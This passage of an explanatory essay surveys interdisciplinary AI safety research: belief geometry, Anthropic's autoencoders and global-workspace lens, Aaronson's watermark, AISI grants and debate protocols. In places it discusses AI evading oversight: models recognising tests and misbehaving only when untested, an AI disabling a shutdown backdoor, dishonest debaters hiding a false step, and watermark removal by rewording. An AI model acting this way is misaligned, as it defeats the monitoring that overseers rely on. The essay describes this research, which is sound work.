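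Simplex has since extended the theory in several directions, which are listed in its March 2026 advertisement for a research scientist. In one project, researchers studied how a transformer, which reads its context in parallel, can carry out an update that runs one symbol at a time. They found that it divides the calculation among its attention heads, and they correctly predicted details of the attention patterns. Another project dealt with training data that mixes several sources, where the network must infer both which source it is reading and that source's current state. In a third, researchers found that networks learn the geometry of quantum states when quantum mathematics gives the smallest description of the data.

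*Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026) offers a partial answer to the shortage of dimensions. It belongs to a line of work in which the network splits its representation of the world into parts and keeps a separate belief about each. Suppose a process consists of ten independent switches, each on or off. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, so a joint belief needs 1,023 dimensions, while ten separate beliefs need only ten. Real text is unlikely to divide so neatly, but even an approximate division would save many dimensions.

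A direct search in a language model has produced much less. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), a project that Simplex supported with a scholarship and computing power, tested a search method on a toy network with known beliefs before using it to look for simplexes in a language model, where the answer was unknown. The main danger was an artefact the author calls tiling, in which several detectors that each cover a different part of one ordinary variable can together trace out a triangle, even though the network isn't holding a mixture of beliefs. Only one cluster of detectors passed both a prediction test and a test in which the author changed the activations and watched the effect.

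Later papers still mostly study processes whose answers are known. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) returns to Mess3 to study how the representations change with scale. *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026) extends the approach to interacting agents. It again specifies the process, calculates the geometry and checks whether it appears in the network. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) identifies a gap that matters for safety. Researchers can know what an ideal predictor would represent and still not know whether a network will generalise to sequences unlike any in its training data.

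In March 2026, Simplex's goals still included finding belief geometry in large language models and developing tools "reliable enough to matter for safety". It also said it had a team dedicated to finding where its theory fails. The theory has passed demanding tests on small networks, but there is little evidence that it describes real language models.

### What physics added at Simplex

Interpretability researchers rarely have known answers to test against. The physicists' earlier work gave the team processes with complicated but exactly known answers. Mess3 came from a 2017 paper by James Crutchfield and Sarah Marzen, a co-author of the 2024 experiment. Random-Random-XOR and part of the mathematics of belief updating came from 2018 papers by Riechers and Crutchfield.

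The idea of a belief state was less new to machine learning. *Beliefs in feedback* points out that reinforcement-learning researchers had reached the same concept by other routes, in work going back to 1965. The physicists added the practice of calculating the full geometry and treating it as a prediction about activations. An engineer who knew the reinforcement-learning literature could have done this, but Shai and colleagues appear to have been the first.

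Neuroscience's contribution is harder to identify. Simplex says it combines the best of physics and computational neuroscience, but this is the founders' own description. Neuroscientists often use a linear fit to read a known variable out of recorded brain activity, and Shai would have been familiar with that method. But machine-learning researchers were already doing the same with neural networks, using what they call linear probes.

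The first experiment also needed little engineering. The network was tiny, and Keenan Pepper, another participant in the 2024 hackathon, soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Simplex looks for people skilled in both theory and engineering and expects them to pursue their own ideas, which also suggests that it doesn't strictly divide the labour. In practice, it is closer to a team of researchers with both skills than to a theorist paired with an engineer.

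In August 2025, when Mahalingam (2025) interviewed its founders in *Understanding intelligence*, Simplex was a grantee of the Astera Institute, a research organisation with an endowment of more than $3 billion. By March 2026, Simplex was leading the safety part of Astera's Neuro-AI programme and had a second team in London.

### Anthropic's team and the work of scaling

In *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), Anthropic reported that its interpretability team had 17 people, ten of them hired during 2023, and estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. A month later the team had 18 members. Anthropic's current team page doesn't give a headcount. Author counts are a poor guide to the team's size, since the main 2024 study had 26 authors, including people from elsewhere in the company. The main 2026 study has 16, only four of whom also worked on the 2024 study.

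Many of Anthropic's interpretability researchers came from other fields. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Interpretability Research Team* preserves a February 2026 version of the company's page, which mentions careers in astronomy, physics, mathematics, biology and data visualisation. In an older recruiting message, Anthropic said that most members had worked in other fields, and also listed neuroscience and software engineering. The company did not say how many people came from each field or what their training had contributed to particular results.

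The team's best-known early project used sparse autoencoders, the dictionary tool that later disappointed DeepMind's researchers. The tool addresses a problem called superposition. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has activations, so each activation takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret alone. Each item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a direction, called a feature, and the autoencoder approximates a set of activations x as

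x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Here λ sets the strength of the second penalty and is unrelated to the learning coefficient. Two features of length 1 along the axes can reconstruct x = (1, 1) with a penalty of 2λ. One feature of length 1 along the diagonal can do so with a penalty of 1.41λ, so if this combination comes up often, training tends to produce a separate feature for it.

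In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to flaws in computer code, deception or flattery. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

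The mathematics fits in two lines, but training took a huge amount of computation. Anthropic has not disclosed how many activations Sonnet has per layer. If the number were 5,000, the largest autoencoder would have had about 336 billion weights, far too many for one chip. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, Strad's summary of a discussion among the team's members, reports that they found the mathematics fairly simple and the distributed computing hard. They had to split the autoencoder across many chips. They also had to shuffle petabytes of stored activations so that the autoencoder would not learn patterns in their original order. The shuffling slowed experiments so much that the team stopped to redesign it.

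Engineering remained scarce after that project. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement describes engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck and asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software, but no research experience. The salary range is $315,000 to $560,000, so Timaeus's 2025 budget would have paid for fewer than eight such engineers. Anthropic's 2024 *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement, however, says the company has no boundaries between engineering and research and expects technical staff to do both.

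### Where the 2024 method came from, and what became of it

Neuroscience contributed to sparse autoencoders long before Anthropic existed. Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to a paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it to model biological neurons as the few active causes behind natural images. By 2024 the method had its own textbook and a large machine-learning literature. The team needed someone who knew that literature, but that person didn't have to be a neuroscientist.

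Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the training score was only a proxy for what they wanted, a problem DeepMind's team also ran into. In seven cases they compared features with a simpler method of changing the model's behaviour, which used a direction taken from one or two contrasting examples, as in the later Sonnet 4.5 tests. The simpler method worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. They had chosen cases where features already worked, so the comparison favours features.

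Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or detecting misaligned thinking that the model doesn't write down. It changed its priorities partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

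Even the case for training a dictionary has weakened. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a model's individual neurons with no extra training. They could change the model's behaviour with these neurons about as well as with trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

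### A theory of consciousness as a source of experiments

In July 2026 the team published a study that drew much more directly on another field. It used global workspace theory, an influential account of why people can report and reason about only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes.

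In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether some of Claude's internal representations do the same jobs as consciously accessible information in people. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on two other models. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

They first needed a way to find representations that the model could put into words. In a transformer's last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the activations into a score for every token. Activations in earlier layers are in a different format, so applying W to them directly often gives nonsense. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the activations h in a middle layer would alter the final-layer activations, at the same position and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.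 They averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then calculated

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The averaging matters because it removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word. They call the tool the Jacobian lens. The words with the highest scores show what the activations are ready to make the model say, now or later. They call the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe the J-space.

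In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". This result is less surprising because they had built the lens from effects on the model's output, so they also split representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of equal size to the part outside. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped that change from leaking back into the J-space.

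Other experiments tested Claude's control over which concepts appeared in the lens. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the lens, although Claude wrote nothing about fruit. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling Claude to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling Claude to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. Psychologists know a similar effect in people, who find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to.

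The workspace theory also implies that much processing happens outside the workspace. Claude could continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but it did appear when the researchers asked about the passage's tense. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

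The team then used the borrowed theory to design a training method, which was the theory's clearest practical benefit in the study. If a model's silent reasoning passes through things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it reasons when uninterrupted. The team trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original situations, without the interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing 63 ethics-related word directions undid part of the improvement, raising the trained model's score on a deception test from 0.05 to 0.23.

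### Who did the work

Both of Anthropic's large studies end with a statement of who did what. The table shows a selection of the tasks.

| Task | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and method | Trenton Bricken proposed a better form of the sparsity penalty; Chris Olah gave general research guidance | Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived the lens and the link to conscious access; Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew proposed experiments based on workspace theory |
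| Infrastructure | Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across chips; Jonathan Marcus built the large-scale shuffle, with help from Tom Conerly | Mateusz Piotrowski built the system for computing Jacobians efficiently; Ben Thompson and David Abrahams trained sparse autoencoders |
| Experiments | Nick Turner tested whether features matched their labels; Lindsey led the experiments on changing behaviour | Gurnee ran early tests on internal reasoning; Lindsey ran early tests on control and on the effects of later training |
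| Leadership | Tom Henighan led the project; Shan Carter managed the wider team | Lindsey supervised the project |

The 2024 statement opens with a long account of software for running jobs, collecting activations and displaying features. It has no heading for theory, which came largely from earlier papers. The 2026 statement begins with the ideas. As at Timaeus, theorists did more than hand engineers a specification. The people who had the ideas also did much of the testing, and Piotrowski and Gurnee, for instance, wrote the first version of the lens together.

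Contribution statements are better evidence than job titles because they connect named people to tasks. But they are self-reported, mostly list work that reached the final paper, and leave out conversations and abandoned ideas, where a colleague from another field may help most. They also omit people's training, so the 2026 statement doesn't show whether the neuroscience came from a colleague's earlier career or from reading.

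### What the neuroscientists contributed

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists outside Anthropic who helped develop workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments on the workspace study with Lindsey in May and June 2026. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that Anthropic's report was still changing during that time, "partly in response to our queries". They used a different typeface to mark their discussion of findings that came after their first draft. They see several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace in the human brain. Gurnee and colleagues thank them and about twenty other readers, including neuroscientists and philosophers.

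The experts reviewed specific claims, and the report changed as a result. This is stronger evidence of an outside contribution than a company's statement that it hires from many fields. But the experts were outside readers, so no one had to employ them or pair them with an engineer throughout the project.

The lens came from machine learning. It improves on an older method that applies W directly to middle layers, and it uses the averaging of Jacobians from earlier work on how models recall facts. The list of properties that should occur together came from neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues selected representations that the model can report, which is the first property on the list, and then found that these representations also had the other properties.

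Parts of this account did not require neuroscience. Other researchers had already decoded the unspoken middle step of a two-step question and changed the answer by altering that step. Machine-learning researchers had also proposed deliberately building workspaces into networks. The theory gave Gurnee and colleagues a reason to combine such findings and to run tests they might not otherwise have thought of, but an engineer could have learned the theory from published work.

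Gurnee and colleagues discuss at length the limits of the comparison with the brain. Brains sustain the workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. A transformer can also access its earlier representations, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. It is unclear whether anything in Claude matches "ignition", the sudden switch by which information enters the workspace in a brain.

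A harsher critic, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and argues that none of the study's controls addresses this problem. The objection is strong against treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness. It is much weaker against the narrower finding that a small part of the activations controls what the model can report, because the swaps tested that finding and could have failed. Outside researchers are now studying the narrower question too, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking whether a language model's computation depends on such a workspace.

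For safety, the biggest uncertainty is how much the lens misses. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They also found that well-practised tasks bypass the J-space, and a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might do the same. They therefore recommend the lens as one monitoring tool among several and don't claim it would reveal every dangerous plan.

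## Academic theorists working with safety organisations

Dehaene and Naccache advised Anthropic on one study for a couple of months. Other academics have worked with safety organisations for years, either on leave at a company or at their own university on a grant. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has done both.

### A quantum-computing theorist at OpenAI

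Aaronson had spent about 20 years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do when OpenAI approached him in spring 2022. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever recruited him to spend a year on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In a podcast interview during his leave, he told Daniel Filan that he was very sceptical at first because so many people knew more about AI than he did. He stayed for two years, working mostly from Austin.

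OpenAI wanted a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much computation different problems take, because of results on interactive proofs. Aaronson recalled this pitch in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). Complexity theorists have proved that a weak verifier can check the answers of a far more powerful prover, even an untrustworthy one, by choosing its questions well. People supervising a superhuman AI would be in the verifier's position. But the theorems cover only claims that someone can state mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice to humans" that way. In their weekly calls, Sutskever would encourage Aaronson's concrete projects and then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson could only promise to keep thinking about it.

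Scott Aaronson looked for safety problems where theory could help and OpenAI could use the answer in a current product, and had worried that he would find none. His main project became a watermark for text, a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words that would let OpenAI show later that its model had written a passage. Most of the misuses he could think of, from plagiarism to mass propaganda, depended on hiding the model's involvement.

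### How the watermark works

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the company's server then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed how the server picks the token, but not the probabilities.

His method uses a pseudorandom function, a standard tool of cryptography. It turns a secret key and a short run of tokens into a number r between 0 and 1, and without the key nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from random ones. The server takes the last four tokens of the text, tries each candidate i as the fifth, and gets a number rᵢ for each. If pᵢ is the model's probability for candidate i, the server outputs the candidate with the largest value of

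rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the key gives them r = 0.5 and r = 0.4. The first scores 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and the second 0.4^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.05, so the server outputs the first. Unlikely tokens are at a disadvantage because their r, a number below 1, is raised to a higher power, which makes it smaller. The server would have output the second token only if its r had been above 0.74.

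The rule handicaps unlikely tokens by exactly the right amount. To someone without the key, each r looks like a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that candidate i scores below some value x is the chance that rᵢ is below x^pᵢ, which is x^pᵢ itself. The chance that all the other candidates score below x is the product of their chances. Their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the product is x^(1−pᵢ). Candidate i therefore wins with probability

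∫₀¹ pᵢx^(pᵢ−1) · x^(1−pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ

The first factor is the density of candidate i's score at x, and the second is the chance that every other candidate scores lower. The powers of x cancel. In the example, the first token still comes up 70% of the time.

OpenAI could check a text later without the prompt or the probabilities, because each r depends only on the key and the tokens. The checker recalculates r for every token in the text and adds up

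S = Σ log(1/(1 − r))

In text from any other source, the r's are ordinary random numbers and each token adds 1 on average. A 200-token text scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r's. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1.5 on average, and one with probability 1/4 adds about 2.08. If every token in a 200-token watermarked text were chosen from two equally likely options, the text would score about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for other text.

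Real text is more predictable. After "The ball rolls down the", the model is more than 99% sure of "hill", and a list of prime numbers leaves almost nothing to choose. If only one token in five offers an even choice, 200 tokens score just 20 points above normal, which could easily be chance. Getting back to seven standard deviations takes 5,000 tokens. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

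log(1/α) / δ²

where α is the acceptable error rate and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how freely the model could choose. One-fifth of the entropy requires 25 times as many tokens, as in the example.

The run length of five tokens is a compromise. Changing one token spoils up to five runs. Replacing one token in ten at random leaves about 59% of the runs intact (0.9⁵), and replacing one in four leaves about 24%. Shorter runs would survive editing better, but they recur more often, so the model would favour the same few combinations and readers might notice.

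### What the engineer added, and a gap in the guarantee

The theorem didn't show whether real text had enough entropy, or whether the constants the formula leaves out were small enough for practical use. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and by November 2022 a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

The two roles were more separate here than at Timaeus or Anthropic. The watermark is a wrapper around the model, so Aaronson could prove things about it without understanding the network inside, and Kirchner could presumably build it without following the proof. Few alignment problems allow this separation. Aaronson contrasted the project with interpretability, which he called hugely important but almost entirely empirical.

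Other academics soon found a weakness in the guarantee. The proof assumes that each r is fresh, but the same run of tokens always gives the same r, so when a phrase recurs the server favours the same continuation. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that Aaronson's scheme and a rival scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues systematically bias a model's output, and that the bias is easy to see on some prompts. The Stanford researchers designed watermarks that provably leave the output distribution unchanged up to a chosen length. Three theoretical computer scientists, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, then improved Aaronson's scheme so that nobody without the key could feasibly detect any difference.

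### From a shelved prototype to a legal requirement

OpenAI did not release the watermark. Aaronson says its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor. In 2024 the company gave other reasons in public, saying that bad actors could easily get round the watermark and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language (quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI*). In a survey OpenAI had commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide nevertheless supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024). In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, a January 2025 interview, Aaronson said that every company was wary of acting alone.

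Google went ahead with watermarking anyway. Its method, SynthID-Text, samples candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by pseudorandom scores. Aaronson considers it extremely similar to his own method. To check whether watermarking hurt quality, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. But it restricted access to the detector, which frustrated Aaronson's colleagues who wanted to catch students cheating.

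The EU's AI Act then solved the problem of acting alone by requiring providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect, starting on 2 August 2026. Anthropic wrote in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it had adopted a version of SynthID-Text, and it traced this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. In October, OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The companies apply their watermarks in different places and give different people access to the detectors.

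| Company | Method | Where the watermark is on | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's text models | Applicants whom Google approves |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide, including many older Claude models | Anyone, once Anthropic opens its detection service |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and any API customer who turns it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

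TextGrain addresses another side effect of Aaronson's rule. Once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, his rule always picks the same token, so asking the same question twice can produce the same answer. Xiang Li, the textGrain paper's first author, explained the alternative in a Chinese newspaper interview, Fan's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). Suppose a model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probability. Half the possible keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds remain even, and with any one key the server still chooses randomly. TextGrain measures how much randomness the watermark uses and keeps it within a limit. Li is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who will join the statistics department at Rutgers in January 2027. The paper's corresponding author, Weijie Su, is a researcher at OpenAI, so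 the company's second watermark, like its first, came from a collaboration with an academic, this time a statistician.

Aaronson's theorem correctly predicted where such methods would work poorly. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that textGrain's detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and 80% of 200-token ones, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In a test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

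Theorists are still improving the original scheme. In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) proves that a new detector for the scheme is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that the probabilities for successive tokens are independent draws from one distribution, which isn't true of real text. On 2 December 2026, Mistral published a watermark from the same family in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The watermark uses several hidden sets of keys to keep answers varied, and the paper reports detection rates of 91–95% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

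The visit had mixed results as a test of pairing. Aaronson, the theorist, and Kirchner, the engineer, had a working method within months, and it influenced what several companies now use. Others would probably have come up with text watermarking without them, since Kirchenbauer's group developed its method at about the same time. Aaronson's contribution was to show that a watermark need not change the model's probabilities, and Anthropic now uses that argument to reassure its customers. He never published a paper on the scheme, which spread through his talks, including one at Anthropic. The long delay came from a business decision that neither he nor Kirchner could make.

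### Aaronson's own verdict

Sutskever and Leike had resigned from OpenAI by May 2024, and the company split up the Superalignment team they had led, which included Aaronson. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written that month, he said he would spend his last months there trying to get the watermark deployed and then remain mainly an academic. He was open to further visits but never wanted to have to speak for an organisation or censor what he said about his research.

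He now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In October 2025 he described his progress at a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) workshop, in a talk he wrote up as *Theory and AI Alignment*. He said that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment. He had "a collection of vignettes", separate problems where theory had helped or plausibly could. He thought almost all the field's recent progress had come from trying things out, and he fears that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a superintelligence.

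Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they care about stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone and not much about students cheating on term papers. He replied that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its outputs always remain recognisable. His own scheme can't guarantee this, because a student can ask for an essay in French and run it through a translation program.

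Another vignette is a cryptographic off switch. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that someone who trains certain simple models can hide a backdoor in them, a secret input that triggers a chosen behaviour. They argued that finding the backdoor would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Aaronson suggested using such a backdoor to shut down a dangerous AI. But other theorists have since found technical problems in the 2022 paper, and Aaronson pointed out that an AI might disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by wrapping itself in a program that blocks any shutdown.

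His new theorem addresses a problem in interpretability. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, asked about a network that takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. If its weights are random and each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that any one input gives all-negative outputs is 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a network to have no such input, and Christiano conjectured that whenever a network has none, there is a reason short enough to write down and check. If the conjecture is true, some important facts about a network's behaviour have explanations that people could find in its weights.

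Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have not settled it, but they worked out for which random networks the question makes sense. In some networks, different inputs give nearly the same output, so the calculation above fails. They proved that in networks far wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the activation function, the simple curve each neuron applies to its input, averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition but meets it if one subtracts its average.

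This is respectable mathematics, but it is a long way from a safety method, and it involved no engineer. Aaronson wants his group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" to which alignment researchers bring problems, but his central difficulty has been finding good ones. He wrote in 2024 that requests to formalise something are plentiful but already formalised conjectures are much rarer. University theorists seem to need partners who can turn a worry about AI into a precise question, perhaps more than they need partners who can train models.

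### The Alignment Project's grants

The AI Security Institute has tried to supply such questions to many academics at once. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which it published for applicants, is organised largely by discipline, with separate lists of problems for complexity theorists, economists, cognitive scientists and others. Goldwasser is one of the programme's expert advisers. The institute quotes her and Andrea Lincoln, another theoretical computer scientist, praising the programme's pursuit of provable guarantees. But the advisers also include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where the work is largely experimental.

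The programme launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, when the institute announced the first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60.

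Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. According to *The Alignment Project*, the programme's website, recipients also get computing power and an alignment researcher to consult, and can get credits for using commercial models and investment from private funders if their work has commercial uses. The offer doesn't include engineers, so a theorist who needs one has to hire one or find a collaborator. The average grant of about £450,000 would pay for one research engineer at the bottom of Anthropic's salary range for roughly two years, with nothing left for the theorist.

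People from outside machine learning lead two of the three projects the institute described in its announcement. The third, LawZero's Scientist AI, comes from a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. In the first of the two, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design and information design. Mechanism designers choose the rules of an interaction so that participants pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Information designers keep the rules fixed and choose what each participant learns.

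An invented example shows how this could apply to safety tests. Suppose an AI system gains 1 point by misbehaving on a real task and loses 5 by misbehaving in a test. If it can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could, it behaves well only when tested. If it can't, and a share q of its tasks are tests, misbehaving pays only when

1 − q > 5q

which means when fewer than one task in six is a test. The designer can therefore improve behaviour by hiding information, without changing any reward. A system that remembers past tasks might learn to recognise the tests, so the designer also has to decide what it may remember. Bergemann and Morris plan to study this kind of "memory design", along with how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The difficulty will be in the assumption that a model acts like the rational player in an economist's equations, which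 someone will have to test on real models.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford lead the second project, which applies ideas from physics to training. Ordinary training is like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops in a valley that nobody can predict. In Energy Conserving Descent, a method Silverstein and Bruno De Luca developed, the ball has no friction and keeps moving. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely training is to end in a given region.

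Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a larger scale and try a change to the attention part of transformers that might speed it up. They also want to know whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Elliott and colleagues used singular learning theory to derive the danger that training could favour the simpler solutions, and Silverstein and Ganguli have now reached it from a different starting point. Unlike the economists' project, this one includes experiments on neural networks, which Ganguli has studied for more than a decade.

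Both descriptions are of plans, and the grants are less than a year old, which is little time for a theoretical project. Even Timaeus, with its own engineers, needed three years. The institute had said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. It now says on the programme's website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. A single round gives academics little reason to move into alignment, because doctoral students and postdocs need support for several years.

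### Debate: theorems and tests

The institute also does its own theoretical work, mainly on debate, the idea that led OpenAI to approach Aaronson. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

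A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose one AI claims to have added up 1,048,576 numbers, another disputes the total, and the judge has no time to redo the sum. The first AI must split the list in half and give a total for each half, and the judge checks only that the two totals add up to the original claim. If the claim is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the second AI picks a wrong half to split in the next round. After 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both AIs play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

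Perfect play may require an impossible amount of computation from the honest debater. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave protocols in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Those protocols left a problem when debaters break a hard question into smaller ones. A dishonest debater can build an argument with many steps, one of which is false but can't feasibly be found by anyone. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the error.

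The same three researchers proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by which time Irving had moved to the institute. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true, and the prover must challenge one estimate as too high or too low. Suppose an argument has ten steps and one is false, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 0.9, and the prover can't gain by challenging any of these estimates because it doesn't know where the error is. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the argument fails without either AI finding the false step.

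The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. An argument with 100 essential steps can be unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, but if each step has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability is only 37%, and an estimator may be unable to tell 99.9% from 99%. When an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still doesn't reward a false one.

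These are theorems about idealised players, and neither paper tests its protocol on a language model. The theorems also rely on the judge answering the final small questions correctly, which is why Irving and Askell wanted social scientists in the field. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the institute set out what else a developer would have to show, including that the system has learned to debate well and that it stays honest after deployment. Some of the institute's alignment researchers have since left to found Resolution, the organisation that Wang and Murfet joined.

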